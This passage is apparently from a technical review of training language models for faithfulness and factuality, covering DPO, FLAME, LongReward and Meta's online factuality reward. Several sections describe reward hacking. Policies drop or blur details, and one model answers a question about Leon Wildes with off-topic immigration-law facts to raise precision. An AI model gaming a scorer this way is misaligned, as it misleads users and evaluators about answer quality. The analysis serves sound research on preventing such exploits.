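The scorer's figures cover the whole test set, while the human figures come from 100 articles and have margins of error of about five points. Those margins are calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The three raters agreed only 60% of the time on whether the article supported the summary.

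The two gains also did not always match this closely. With the strong penalty, the scorer's pass rate rose by 19 points and the raters' by 12. Filtering the examples raised them by 11 and 4 points. Sampling error could account for these differences, but a developer shouldn't assume that each point of reward will add a point of faithfulness. Roit and colleagues also used a question-answering scorer that was not part of the reward. Its score rose from 41 to 55 with the weak penalty and to 48 with the strong one, which put the versions in the same order as the raters' judgments did.

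### How the summaries changed

To see how the policy earned its reward, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the strong-penalty run for which the classifier changed its label between consecutive checkpoints, usually from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. It also often replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one. For example, a summary that said two astronauts had "landed in Florida" later said they had "returned to Earth", and one that said two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" later said only that they had been arrested.

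This fits the fall in average length from 21.7 to 17.7 words. It may also partly explain the raters' approval, since a summary with fewer side details is almost by definition more concise. It less easily explains the higher marks for capturing the main idea. Cutting a doubtful detail is often good editing in a one-sentence summary, but in a long answer the same habit leads toward the one-claim answer about the bridge.

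With the same settings, the smallest model, a T5 with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed the length of their summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that the frozen copy of a larger model assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective against them.

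The share of summary words that appear in the article also rose, from 69% to 75%, but the typical copied run was still only about one word long. The policy was using the article's vocabulary without copying its sentences. However, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models trained on the share of supported sentences learn to copy.

By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the 100 weak-penalty summaries unfaithful. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues note that he had in fact been an ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it relied on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace later found the same weakness in GPT-4o-mini.

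The model trained with the weak KL penalty did better than the one trained with the strong penalty on every quality question in the table, so in this experiment the stronger penalty mostly limited real improvement. This might not have been true with a longer run or a worse scorer.

### Biographies ranked by FActScore or by confidence

Roit and colleagues gave their model the article as input. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to write from memory, so their experiment concerns factuality rather than faithfulness to a source.

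They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they asked six questions and sampled six answers to each. They scored every answer and paired it with every other answer to the same prompt, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 pairs for each task. They then used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

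One version of the score was FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source, and the other used no source. For the second, GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims and turned each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the fraction of those answers that matched the most common one. The original answer's score was the average of its claims' scores.

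The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama-2, as counted by FActScore. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own assistant, tuned on human preferences. "Examples only" is the model before DPO.

| Version | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
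| Examples only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

The model trained on pairs ranked by FActScore got 10.5% of facts wrong in biographies, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-Chat, which is 58% lower. On medical questions it got 21.7% wrong, compared with 36.4%, which is 40% lower. These headline results compare a model trained for one task with a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-2-Chat itself, its error rate fell by 33% on biographies and 13% on medical questions.

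The test covered only 59 people and 50 conditions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) roughly doubled both numbers in the published version of the paper. Its abstract reports reductions of 53% and 50%, but its table implies 47% for biographies. In that version, training Llama-2-Chat on one task raised its precision on the other by only about two points, so little of the benefit carried over between subjects.

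Training on pairs ranked by FActScore increased the number of correct facts and reduced errors. Training on pairs ranked by confidence removed about as many errors from Llama-2's biographies, but the number of correct facts fell slightly, and in the larger test it fell by 13%.

The confidence score may explain this, because it measures how consistently the model answers the question behind a claim, not whether the claim matches that answer. If a biography gives Ma's birth year as 1951 but the model answers "1955" in 18 of 20 samples, the claim still scores 0.9. The ranking therefore favours biographies that stick to subjects on which the model answers consistently. This is a sensible way to avoid errors, but it also encourages the model to leave things out.

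GPT-4 rated the model tuned on confidence-ranked pairs more fluent than the examples-only model in 75% of comparisons, compared with 33% for the model tuned on FActScore-ranked pairs.

Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to build the training pairs and to measure the results, so they asked people to check 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models. For biographies, precision rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. The scorer was too generous both before and after training, but the gains were nearly equal. For medical answers, precision rose by 18 points by the human count and by 27 by FActScore. The sample is too small to show the exact size of the gains, but the human-measured gains are too large to be explained by scorer exploitation alone.

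### What a whole-answer preference teaches

A ranking by precision can favour an answer simply because it is shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, later matched the lengths of paired answers for this reason. Another problem is that DPO applies one preference to the whole answer. If the preferred biography has nine correct sentences and one false one, DPO makes all ten more likely, and it makes the true sentences in the rejected biography less likely.

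*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computed the loss using only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. This was possible because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its sentences. A trained checker labelled each sentence.

They also reran Tian and colleagues' method on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with training questions on other topics. The model's precision on biographies rose from 30% to 38%. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 24.0, and correct facts from 16.8 to 15.9. The method therefore still reduced errors on a newer model, but it no longer increased the number of correct facts. With masking, precision was slightly higher at 39%, but the biographies contained only 12.2 correct facts.

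On questions like those in training, 78% of the masked model's sentences were correct, up from 49%, according to the checker that had labelled the sentences. According to FActScore, which had no part in the reward, 26% of its claims were correct, up from 19%. Gu and colleagues take the rise in both scores as a sign that the model had not seriously exploited the checker. The two scorers count different units, so their levels aren't comparable. Still, the rise in both is weak reassurance, because the error rate fell by more than half on the checker's measure and by only about 8% on FActScore's.

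### FLAME and the preference for long answers

Tian and colleagues tuned their models for one kind of question at a time. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues studied the general tuning that turns a language model into an assistant, and found that it can encourage hallucination.

Their standard version started from the raw Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on human-written answers to 3,200 instructions, then applied DPO to pairs that the model had ranked for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The DPO stage made biographies 22% longer and added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 incorrect ones per biography, so about 70% of the extra facts were wrong. GPT-4 still preferred the new model's answers to the earlier model's in 73% of comparisons on a set of general instructions. Precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3% on biographies and slightly on one other set of prompts, but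 rose on a third.

The training stage before DPO also caused problems. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write training biographies, some from Wikipedia passages and some from memory. Those written from passages had a precision of 55%, compared with 39% for those written from memory. Yet training on the passage-based biographies gave a model with a precision of 35.7%, below the 37.9% from training on the others. Precision fell to 23.5% when DPO used the passage-based biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones.

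Lin and colleagues argue that such examples teach a model to state facts it doesn't know. At test time it has no passages to consult, so it invents content to match the examples' level of detail. When they instead trained the model with DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, precision rose to 41.6%.

FLAME, short for factuality-aware alignment, applies this lesson to both stages:

1. The model classifies each instruction by whether it calls for a factual answer. A history of coffee does, and a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
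2. For the factual instructions, the first stage uses answers sampled from the raw model in place of the human ones.
3. The DPO stage keeps the helpfulness pairs and adds about 4,200 factuality pairs. Each contains the most and least precise of four answers to a factual instruction, according to a scorer that checks claims against Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues discard a pair if its answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness.

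FLAME's model reached a precision of 47.9% on biographies, 5.6 points above standard tuning. Correct facts rose from 24.6 to 25.9 per biography, and incorrect ones fell from 35.0 to 28.5. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, so helpfulness had not suffered. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO to factuality pairs alone, which is close to what Tian and colleagues had done, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers in only 40.8% of comparisons. FLAME's model also gave less detail about obscure people but kept its detail about famous ones.

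Most of the gain on biographies came from changing the first-stage examples, which raised precision from 42.3% to 46.3%. The factuality pairs, which the scorer ranked, added the last 1.6 points. On the other two sets of factual prompts, the pairs accounted for about two thirds of the gain. FLAME reduced the damage from helpfulness tuning but didn't fully undo it. The final 47.9% on biographies was below the 49.5% that the model had reached before any DPO, and below the 53.1% of the raw model when its prompt included five example biographies.

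The scorer was also weak. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. FActScore, which Lin and colleagues used to measure the results, works in much the same way, so it may well miss the same errors. No people checked the tuned models' answers, and Lin and colleagues describe the risk of reward hacking in this setting as "still unknown".

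### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME at its original size. Their version gained 2.6 points on biographies, compared with the 5.6 that Lin and colleagues had reported, and won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons instead of 51.2%. The original reward models were never released and the original judge model is no longer available, so substitutes may explain part of the shortfall. In this run the factuality pairs added nothing on biographies, where precision was 54.6% after the first stage and 54.2% after DPO.

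Amatya and colleagues also used FLAME and four other methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. As measured by VeriScore, the FLAME model's precision was 33.8% on biographies and 62.1% on other factual prompts, compared with 35.1% and 61.8% for the original model. Neither difference was statistically significant. On short factual questions, the FLAME model declined to answer slightly more often and got about the same number right.

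This test is only weak evidence against FLAME. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, updating only a small set of added weights. The untrained model's answers scored higher than the FLAME model's on FLAME's own reward, adjusted for length. The training apparently failed to raise that reward, so we learn little from the test about how raising it affects factuality.

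## Preference tuning of long-context models with LongReward

The news articles in Roit and colleagues' experiment were short enough for a classifier to process whole, and the models in the other early experiments wrote from memory. Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI built LongReward (ACL 2025), a scorer for much longer sources. They used it to choose preference pairs from answers to questions about documents of up to 64,000 tokens. The documents supported a slightly larger share of the tuned models' claims, but the answers were also much more detailed, so the number of unsupported claims per answer may not have fallen.

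### Why long inputs are harder to score

A developer can give the judge either the whole document or only the passages that a search finds relevant to each claim. Both options cause errors that are rare with short sources.

Judges often stop working properly when given the whole document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on picking the better of two answers about documents of up to 128,000 tokens, where guessing would be right half the time. In a pilot test of four open models, the best was right almost every time on one task when the source was shorter than 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, and none did consistently better at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, too low to be guessing. On long inputs, the judges often did not follow the required answer format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their own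 verdict.

Results were better in their larger test, where Qwen2.5-72B was right 57% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 81% at 128,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 49% to 81%. Longer documents don't make judging easier, so the questions at each length probably differed in difficulty. The "correct" verdicts also came from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer, not from people. The benchmark shows that many judges do poorly on long inputs, but it can't separate the effect of length from these other causes.

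Newer judges are still less reliable on long inputs. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess a model's handling of a long history. It found that beyond 32,000 tokens, many judges became inconsistent when the order of the two options was swapped. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared GPT-5.6 with cheap models that output a verdict without writing reasoning. The best of these matched GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off on standard comparisons, but were 10 to 12 points less accurate on long inputs.

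Searching for passages keeps each check short, but a true claim can fail because the search missed the passage that supports it. Some claims have no single supporting passage. For example, a judge has to read a whole inspection report to confirm that it never recommends closing a bridge. A search based on the answer's claims also can't reveal what the answer left out.

### How LongReward scores an answer

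The judge in LongReward is GLM-4, a general model from Zhipu AI. It gives each answer four scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is their average. Zhang and colleagues divided the scoring so that no call to the judge needs the whole document.

| Score | What it grades | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Whether the answer is relevant and meets the request | Question and answer |
| Logicality | Whether the answer contradicts itself or reasons badly | Question and answer |
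| Faithfulness | How many of the answer's factual statements the document supports | Each statement with five 128-token passages |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers the relevant points in the document | Notes on every 4,096-token segment |

For faithfulness, the judge first lists the answer's factual statements, which are usually whole sentences. A search step finds the five passages closest to each statement, and the judge rates the statement as fully supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). For n statements with ratings a₁ to aₙ:

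faithfulness = 10 · (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

FActScore splits answers into single facts, but Zhang and colleagues kept whole sentences. Long-context models tend to copy sentences from the source, which makes the matching passage easier to find, and fewer statements need fewer checks. However, the score is coarser, since a sentence that combines one supported claim with one invented claim can earn half marks. The judge is also instructed to give full marks only to statements that are "almost exactly the same" as part of the passages, so a correct paraphrase may score lower than a copied sentence.

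The judge does not check conclusions that the answer draws from its own earlier sentences, so an unfounded closing summary can go undetected. The five passages total 640 tokens, or 1% of a 64,000-token document, so the score depends heavily on which passages the search finds.

To score completeness, the judge reads the document one segment at a time and notes whatever is relevant to the question. It then compares the answer with the combined notes.

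Scoring answers this way takes a lot of computation. An answer with ten factual statements needs about 14 calls to the judge, and taking notes on a 64,000-token document needs another 16. If a developer reuses the notes to score ten such answers to the same question, the total is about 156 calls per question, or about 1.6 million for 10,000 questions.

Averaging the four scores keeps the one-claim answer about the bridge from beating the ten-claim answer with two errors. The one-claim answer might get 10 each for faithfulness and logicality but 2 for helpfulness and 1 for completeness, an average of 5.75. The ten-claim answer might get 10 for logicality and 8 each for faithfulness, helpfulness and completeness, an average of 8.5.

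But averaging lets extra detail offset extra errors. Suppose one answer makes 8 statements, all supported, and a fuller one makes 20, of which 4 are unsupported. The fuller answer scores two points lower on faithfulness. If it scores three points higher on completeness and the other scores stay the same, its reward is 0.25 higher.

### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on 76,000 ordinary chat examples and 10,000 questions about long documents, with GLM-4 writing both the questions and the answers. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers that the trained model wrote to each question. They set β to 0.15 and added a term to the loss:

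loss = DPO loss − 0.1 · log π(y⁺|x)

DPO only widens the difference in likelihood between the two answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely during training. The extra term counteracts this.

GPT-4o graded the models' answers against reference answers on 50 queries from LongBench-Chat and 2,350 questions from LongBench, two long-document benchmarks. In the table, "examples only" is the model before DPO, and "answer-only reward" is the model after DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model that was given the question and answer but not the document.

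| Version | LongBench-Chat | One document | Several documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, examples only | 69.8 | 66.1 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, answer-only reward | 67.4 | 65.0 | 49.6 | 42.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama, LongReward | 72.6 | 67.8 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM, examples only | 64.8 | 68.4 | 50.9 | 42.1 | 56.6 |
| GLM, answer-only reward | 66.6 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 59.9 |
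| GLM, LongReward | 69.2 | 71.9 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 62.1 |

LongReward raised the average by 4.9 points for Llama and 5.5 for GLM. More than half of Llama's gain came from questions about several documents. These grades measure overall quality, and hallucination is only one reason for a low grade. The reward model that never saw the document produced a gain of 3.3 points for GLM and 1.2 for Llama, so much of GLM's gain didn't require checking the source.

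Two of the authors compared Llama's answers before and after DPO on the 50 LongBench-Chat queries, without labels showing which model wrote each answer. They rated the tuned model's answer more faithful in 16 comparisons (32%) and less faithful in 2 (4%), with ties in the rest. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. Overall, the tuned model won 54% of comparisons and lost 8%. But both raters belonged to the team that designed the scorer, and they followed its grading principles, which treat faithfulness as a proportion. An answer with more errors could therefore still win if it made many more claims.

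In one published example, a user asks when the Russian occupation of Kherson began and ended. The source gave only the month it ended, but the earlier model gave the date as 10 November 2022. The tuned model wrote "November 2022". It became more faithful by leaving out a detail, as often happened with Roit and colleagues' summaries. In another example, a user asks for a film character's three wishes. The earlier model missed one and invented another, while the tuned model found all three, so its answer was more complete as well as more faithful.

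### Unsupported facts per answer

Zhang and colleagues also applied FActScore to answers to 260 of the test questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check the facts in each answer against the long documents. Multiplying the average number of facts per answer by the share that failed gives a rough count of unsupported facts per answer.

| Version | Facts per answer | Share supported | Unsupported facts per answer |
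|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, examples only | 21.76 | 91.94% | 1.75 |
| Llama, LongReward | 32.86 | 92.85% | 2.35 |
| GLM, examples only | 18.41 | 91.43% | 1.58 |
| GLM, LongReward | 28.05 | 93.62% | 1.79 |

The share of unsupported facts fell from 8.1% to 7.2% for Llama and from 8.6% to 6.4% for GLM. But the answers contained about 50% more facts, so the number of unsupported facts rose by about a third for Llama and an eighth for GLM. These counts are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages. If longer answers tend to have a higher share of errors, the true counts are higher.

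Zhang and colleagues conclude that LongReward reduces hallucination. By this measure, it lowered the share of claims that were unsupported but slightly raised the number of unsupported claims per answer. Llama's answers gained about 11 facts each, of which roughly 0.6 were unsupported, a lower rate than in the original answers. In the FLAME study, where the model had no source to consult, helpfulness tuning added mostly false facts.

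Someone who needs every statement in an answer to be right may still be worse off. If errors were independent, the share of answers with no unsupported facts would fall from about 16% to 9% for Llama and from 19% to 16% for GLM.

Errors by the checker, GPT-4o-mini, could change these results. Suppose it wrongly rejected 5% of the supported facts, perhaps because the search missed the right passages, and made no other errors. Longer answers would then get more false alarms. After correcting for these, Llama's answers would have about 0.7 unsupported facts both before and after tuning, and GLM's would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

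Llama's improvement in the rate is also uncertain. The difference of 0.9 points is only about twice the standard error even if we assume that all facts are independent, which isn't true of facts in the same answer. FActScore may also miss the same errors as the faithfulness part of the reward, because the two work in much the same way. The evidence for a lower rate of hallucination is reasonable for GLM and weak for Llama, and neither model clearly produced fewer hallucinations per answer.

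### How often the scorer agrees with people

To test the scorer, Zhang and colleagues rated sampled answers to LongBench-Chat queries by hand and formed 464 pairs. They counted how often each scoring method agreed with the human raters on which answer was better, where guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| Without helpfulness | 63.1% |
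| Without logicality | 62.3% |
| Without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| Without completeness | 57.8% |
| Answer-only reward model | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 comparing both answers with the whole document | 57.1% |

The scorer's preference therefore differed from people's on about one pair in three. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, citing an earlier study in which a reward method with about 65% accuracy could guide reinforcement learning. Their argument is sound if the errors are random, because over thousands of pairs, two right preferences for every wrong one still move the model in the right direction. The training pairs were probably also easier to rank, because each set the best of ten answers against the worst.

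Training on more pairs does not average out systematic errors. If the scorer overrates copied sentences, for example, many of the wrong preferences will favour copying, and more pairs will strengthen the habit. An agreement rate of 66.2% is compatible with either random or systematic errors.

Dropping the faithfulness or completeness score reduced agreement to 57.8%, about the level of the reward model that ignores the document. One likely reason is that these are the only two scores that use the document. They also offset each other's biases. Completeness favours answers that cover more material, and its instructions don't mention invented claims. Faithfulness penalises inventions but gives full marks to an answer that makes a single safe claim. Zhang and colleagues report only the drop in agreement. Each agreement figure has a margin of error of at least four points, because all 464 pairs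 come from the same 50 queries.

Other researchers now use LongReward's four scores for evaluation. *LongCrafter* (2026), which presents a method for generating training questions about long documents, reports 3.94 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 1.59 for the weakest alternative. Such a result would be much weaker evidence for a model tuned with LongReward, because the model would be tested on the same criteria it was trained to satisfy.

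### Reward models that learn to use the source

Zhang and colleagues suggested replacing the many calls to GLM-4 with a small reward model that could score answers faster and more cheaply. Most existing reward models learned from general conversations, where raters care about helpfulness and style, so several groups have trained new ones on answers that depend on a source.

Tang and colleagues needed reliable verdicts on long documents to train a reward model, but judges are unreliable at that length. They first cut each document down to the parts relevant to the question and had a strong model judge the answers from this short version. They then put the discarded text back and trained the reward model to reach the same verdict on the full document. After this and a second stage of training, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across lengths rose from 38% to 62%, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro,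 though its accuracy at 8,000 tokens was still only 52%.

They also used a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to pick the better of two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts. Further training on the chosen answers improved a model's LongBench results, but training on the dataset's own answers made them worse.

In a separate project, *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to label 33,000 pairs of answers for hallucination, coverage, wordiness and citation of sources. In a sample of 300 pairs, o3 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81% of the time. The best existing reward model matched o3's labels on 78% of the test pairs, and a Llama-3.1-8B reward model trained on these new pairs matched them on 86%.

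Zhang, Song and colleagues then used the new reward model in online training. In comparisons with the original 8-billion-parameter model, o3 preferred the tuned model's answers 88% of the time, compared with 72% when the best existing reward model supplied the reward. The new reward model sometimes overrated the policy it had trained. On web questions, it gave a 3-billion-parameter model a win rate of 84%, while o3 gave it 72%. Because o3 had labelled the training pairs, its ratings aren't independent either. HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers, provides a better check, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 38% to 48%.

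These results cover shorter sources than the project's title suggests. The reward model's training inputs were at most 4,096 tokens, and a third of the pairs were summaries of the same kind of BBC article that Roit and colleagues used.

A reward model also needs to detect when the source doesn't contain an answer. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) built 4,000 training pairs from search questions and retrieved documents. The preferred answer was relevant and supported, or a refusal if the documents lacked the necessary information. On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 such comparisons, the paper's best reward model was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best earlier model of the same type, which was trained on 80,000 general pairs. The paper's best model reached only 56.9% when the documents were left out of training.

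The difference was largest for refusals. When the documents didn't contain the answer, one earlier reward model preferred the correct refusal 8% of the time, compared with 82% for the best new model. A policy trained on the earlier model's scores would probably learn to invent answers.

The older reward models scored higher than RAGferee's on a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench (74% versus 63% for the best of each). But removing the documents from that benchmark lowered the older models' scores by only about four points and raised RAGferee's. Coman and colleagues infer that the benchmark mostly tests general preferences. They have not yet used their reward models to train a policy.

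Answer length can distort this kind of training. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They used DPO, which bases an answer's score on its log-probability. This is a sum over tokens, and each token lowers it, so long answers tend to score worse whatever they contain. Refusals are usually short and invented legal answers are usually long, so a model can learn to score answers by length instead of by evidence.

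Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues then added versions of the refusals and faulty answers that were closer in length to the good answers, and accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general source-based pairs raised it to 84.9%. The test has only 156 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points, but the gain of about 20 points from balancing the lengths is much larger.

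Training on the Victorian and general pairs also improved accuracy on questions about US housing statutes, from 54% to 70%. The gain on US bar exam questions, from 56% to 61%, was within the margin of error. Franzone and colleagues tested only whether the models could choose between answers, and they leave open whether a better legal reward model leads to more faithful legal writing.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

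LongReward's pairs can differ in length, order, style and dozens of claims, and the scorer gets about a third of its rankings wrong on the human test. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) started with a correct answer about a set of regulations and changed one detail to create the rejected answer, so they knew which answer was wrong without using a scorer. A pressure limit of 70 megapascals might become 75, or "shall" might become "should". Other changes swapped a unit, widened the scope of a rule or removed a condition.

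This also focuses the training on the changed details. Before a changed detail, the two answers have identical tokens and context, so those tokens cancel out in the DPO loss. The tokens after it are also identical, but their probabilities can differ slightly because the preceding text has changed. Liu and colleagues found that the training signal was 3.8 times as strong at the changed details as elsewhere, whereas with ordinary pairs it was almost even.

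They tested the method on Chinese, US and EU regulations and on synthetic documents, with up to 15 documents in one prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 28% of the details wrong. DPO on ordinary pairs reduced this to 15%, and DPO on the single-detail pairs reduced it to 11%. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 14% to 6%. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on financial filings also fell, from 26% to 15%, without any training on them.

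Long inputs remained harder. The table shows the share of details that the 7-billion-parameter model got wrong.

| Input length in tokens | Before training | After single-detail DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000–16,000 | 22% | 8% | 64% |
| 16,000–32,000 | 29% | 11% | 62% |
| 32,000–64,000 | 36% | 15% | 58% |

The error rate is the share of the reference details that the model gets wrong, and a missing detail counts as wrong. A model therefore can't lower its error rate by being vague, though it can raise its precision that way. But the error rate doesn't count invented requirements that have no counterpart in the reference list. The method also needs a correct answer with labelled details to start from, which experts had to provide for the real regulations. It trains directly against only the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues chose.

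## Online training on counted facts at Meta: accurate answers that miss the question

The LongReward team scored all its answers before training began. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta instead used a scorer to grade new answers from Llama-3.1-8B as it trained. The paper came out in August 2025, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. When the researchers rewarded only accurate claims, the model's answers became far more accurate by the scorer's count, but GPT-4o more often preferred the model's answers from before this training. Adding a judge's assessment of each answer to the reward reversed that preference and kept most of the accuracy gain.

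The researchers wanted to improve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They tested several models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 45%, compared with 55% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, had 38%, compared with 51% for its counterpart, Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training rewards mathematics and programming but neglects facts.

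### What carries over to faithfulness

The model wrote from memory, and the scorer, VeriScore, checked its claims against web search results, so the experiment measures factuality rather than faithfulness to a source document. But VeriScore counts only how many claims an answer makes and how many of them the evidence supports. A scorer that checks claims against a contract or an inspection report produces the same two counts, and neither depends on whether a claim helps answer the question.

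An answer about the bridge that gave only the report's page count and the name of its printer would therefore have perfect precision. Supplying a document may even make this exploit easier, because the model can copy true statements from it.

The pressure to leave things out may be weaker when the model has a document. A model writing from memory often can't look up a date it doesn't know, so it can avoid an error only by omitting the date. A model with a document can look the date up, so training might teach it to read more carefully. The document also limits how many supported facts the model can add as padding, and a judge that reads the document can detect what an answer left out. Meta's gains may therefore differ in size when the model has a document, though the incentive is still there.

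### Fewer claims, or easier ones

The Meta researchers describe two ways a model can raise its score without writing better answers. One is to say less, since stating one correct fact is much easier than stating fifty. In their experiments, models trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

A model can also change the subject. In an early run, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information about immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts on that topic. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article.

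*Core* (2024), a paper on making precision scores harder to manipulate, had anticipated this problem. It suggested that a model could score high on precision by stating obvious facts about a subject or by repeating whatever is most likely to be true.

Adding such claims can raise an answer's precision. Suppose an answer makes T claims, F of them supported, and the model adds one more with probability p of being supported. The expected precision becomes (F + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than F/T whenever p is greater than F/T. If 70% of an answer's claims are supported, adding any statement with a better than 70% chance of support raises the expected score. General statements about immigration law easily exceed that threshold, while specific statements about one lawyer's career often don't.

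### The three-part reward

To block both exploits, the researchers combined three terms:

r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

F and T are the numbers of supported and total claims, as before. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of the detail term, and μ sets the weight of the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

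The judge is the untrained Llama-3.1-8B itself. It writes its own answer to the question, compares the two and picks the better one. It is instructed not to let length influence the verdict and not to check facts. It can therefore favour a fluent but made-up answer, which the precision term has to penalize.

The added 1 prevents division by zero, and it also changes which answer scores higher. With plain precision, the one-claim answer about the bridge scores 1.0 and the answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8. With the smoothed version, they score 1/2 (0.50) and 8/11 (0.73). Amatya and colleagues point out that, at equal precision, the added 1 always favours the answer with more claims. At 80% precision, an answer with 10 claims scores 0.73 and one with 40 claims scores 0.78.

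The original VeriScore program was also too slow, because it does most of its work one step at a time and takes about two minutes per answer. The Meta researchers extracted claims from all of an answer's sentences at once, ran the web searches in parallel, and verified the claims together. With eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B running on 32 graphics processors, an average check took less than five seconds. Their online training needed about 16,000 checks, which would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one if run one after another.

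### The training runs

Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions, modelled on real chatbot queries and on fact-seeking questions. For 3,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers each, following two worked examples in which a model double-checks names and dates before answering. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the most precise answer to each question. This supervised training raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

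They used the other 4,000 questions for online training with a variant of GRPO. The model wrote four answers to each question. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the four, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

The table shows results for different rewards, averaged over the six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

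| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
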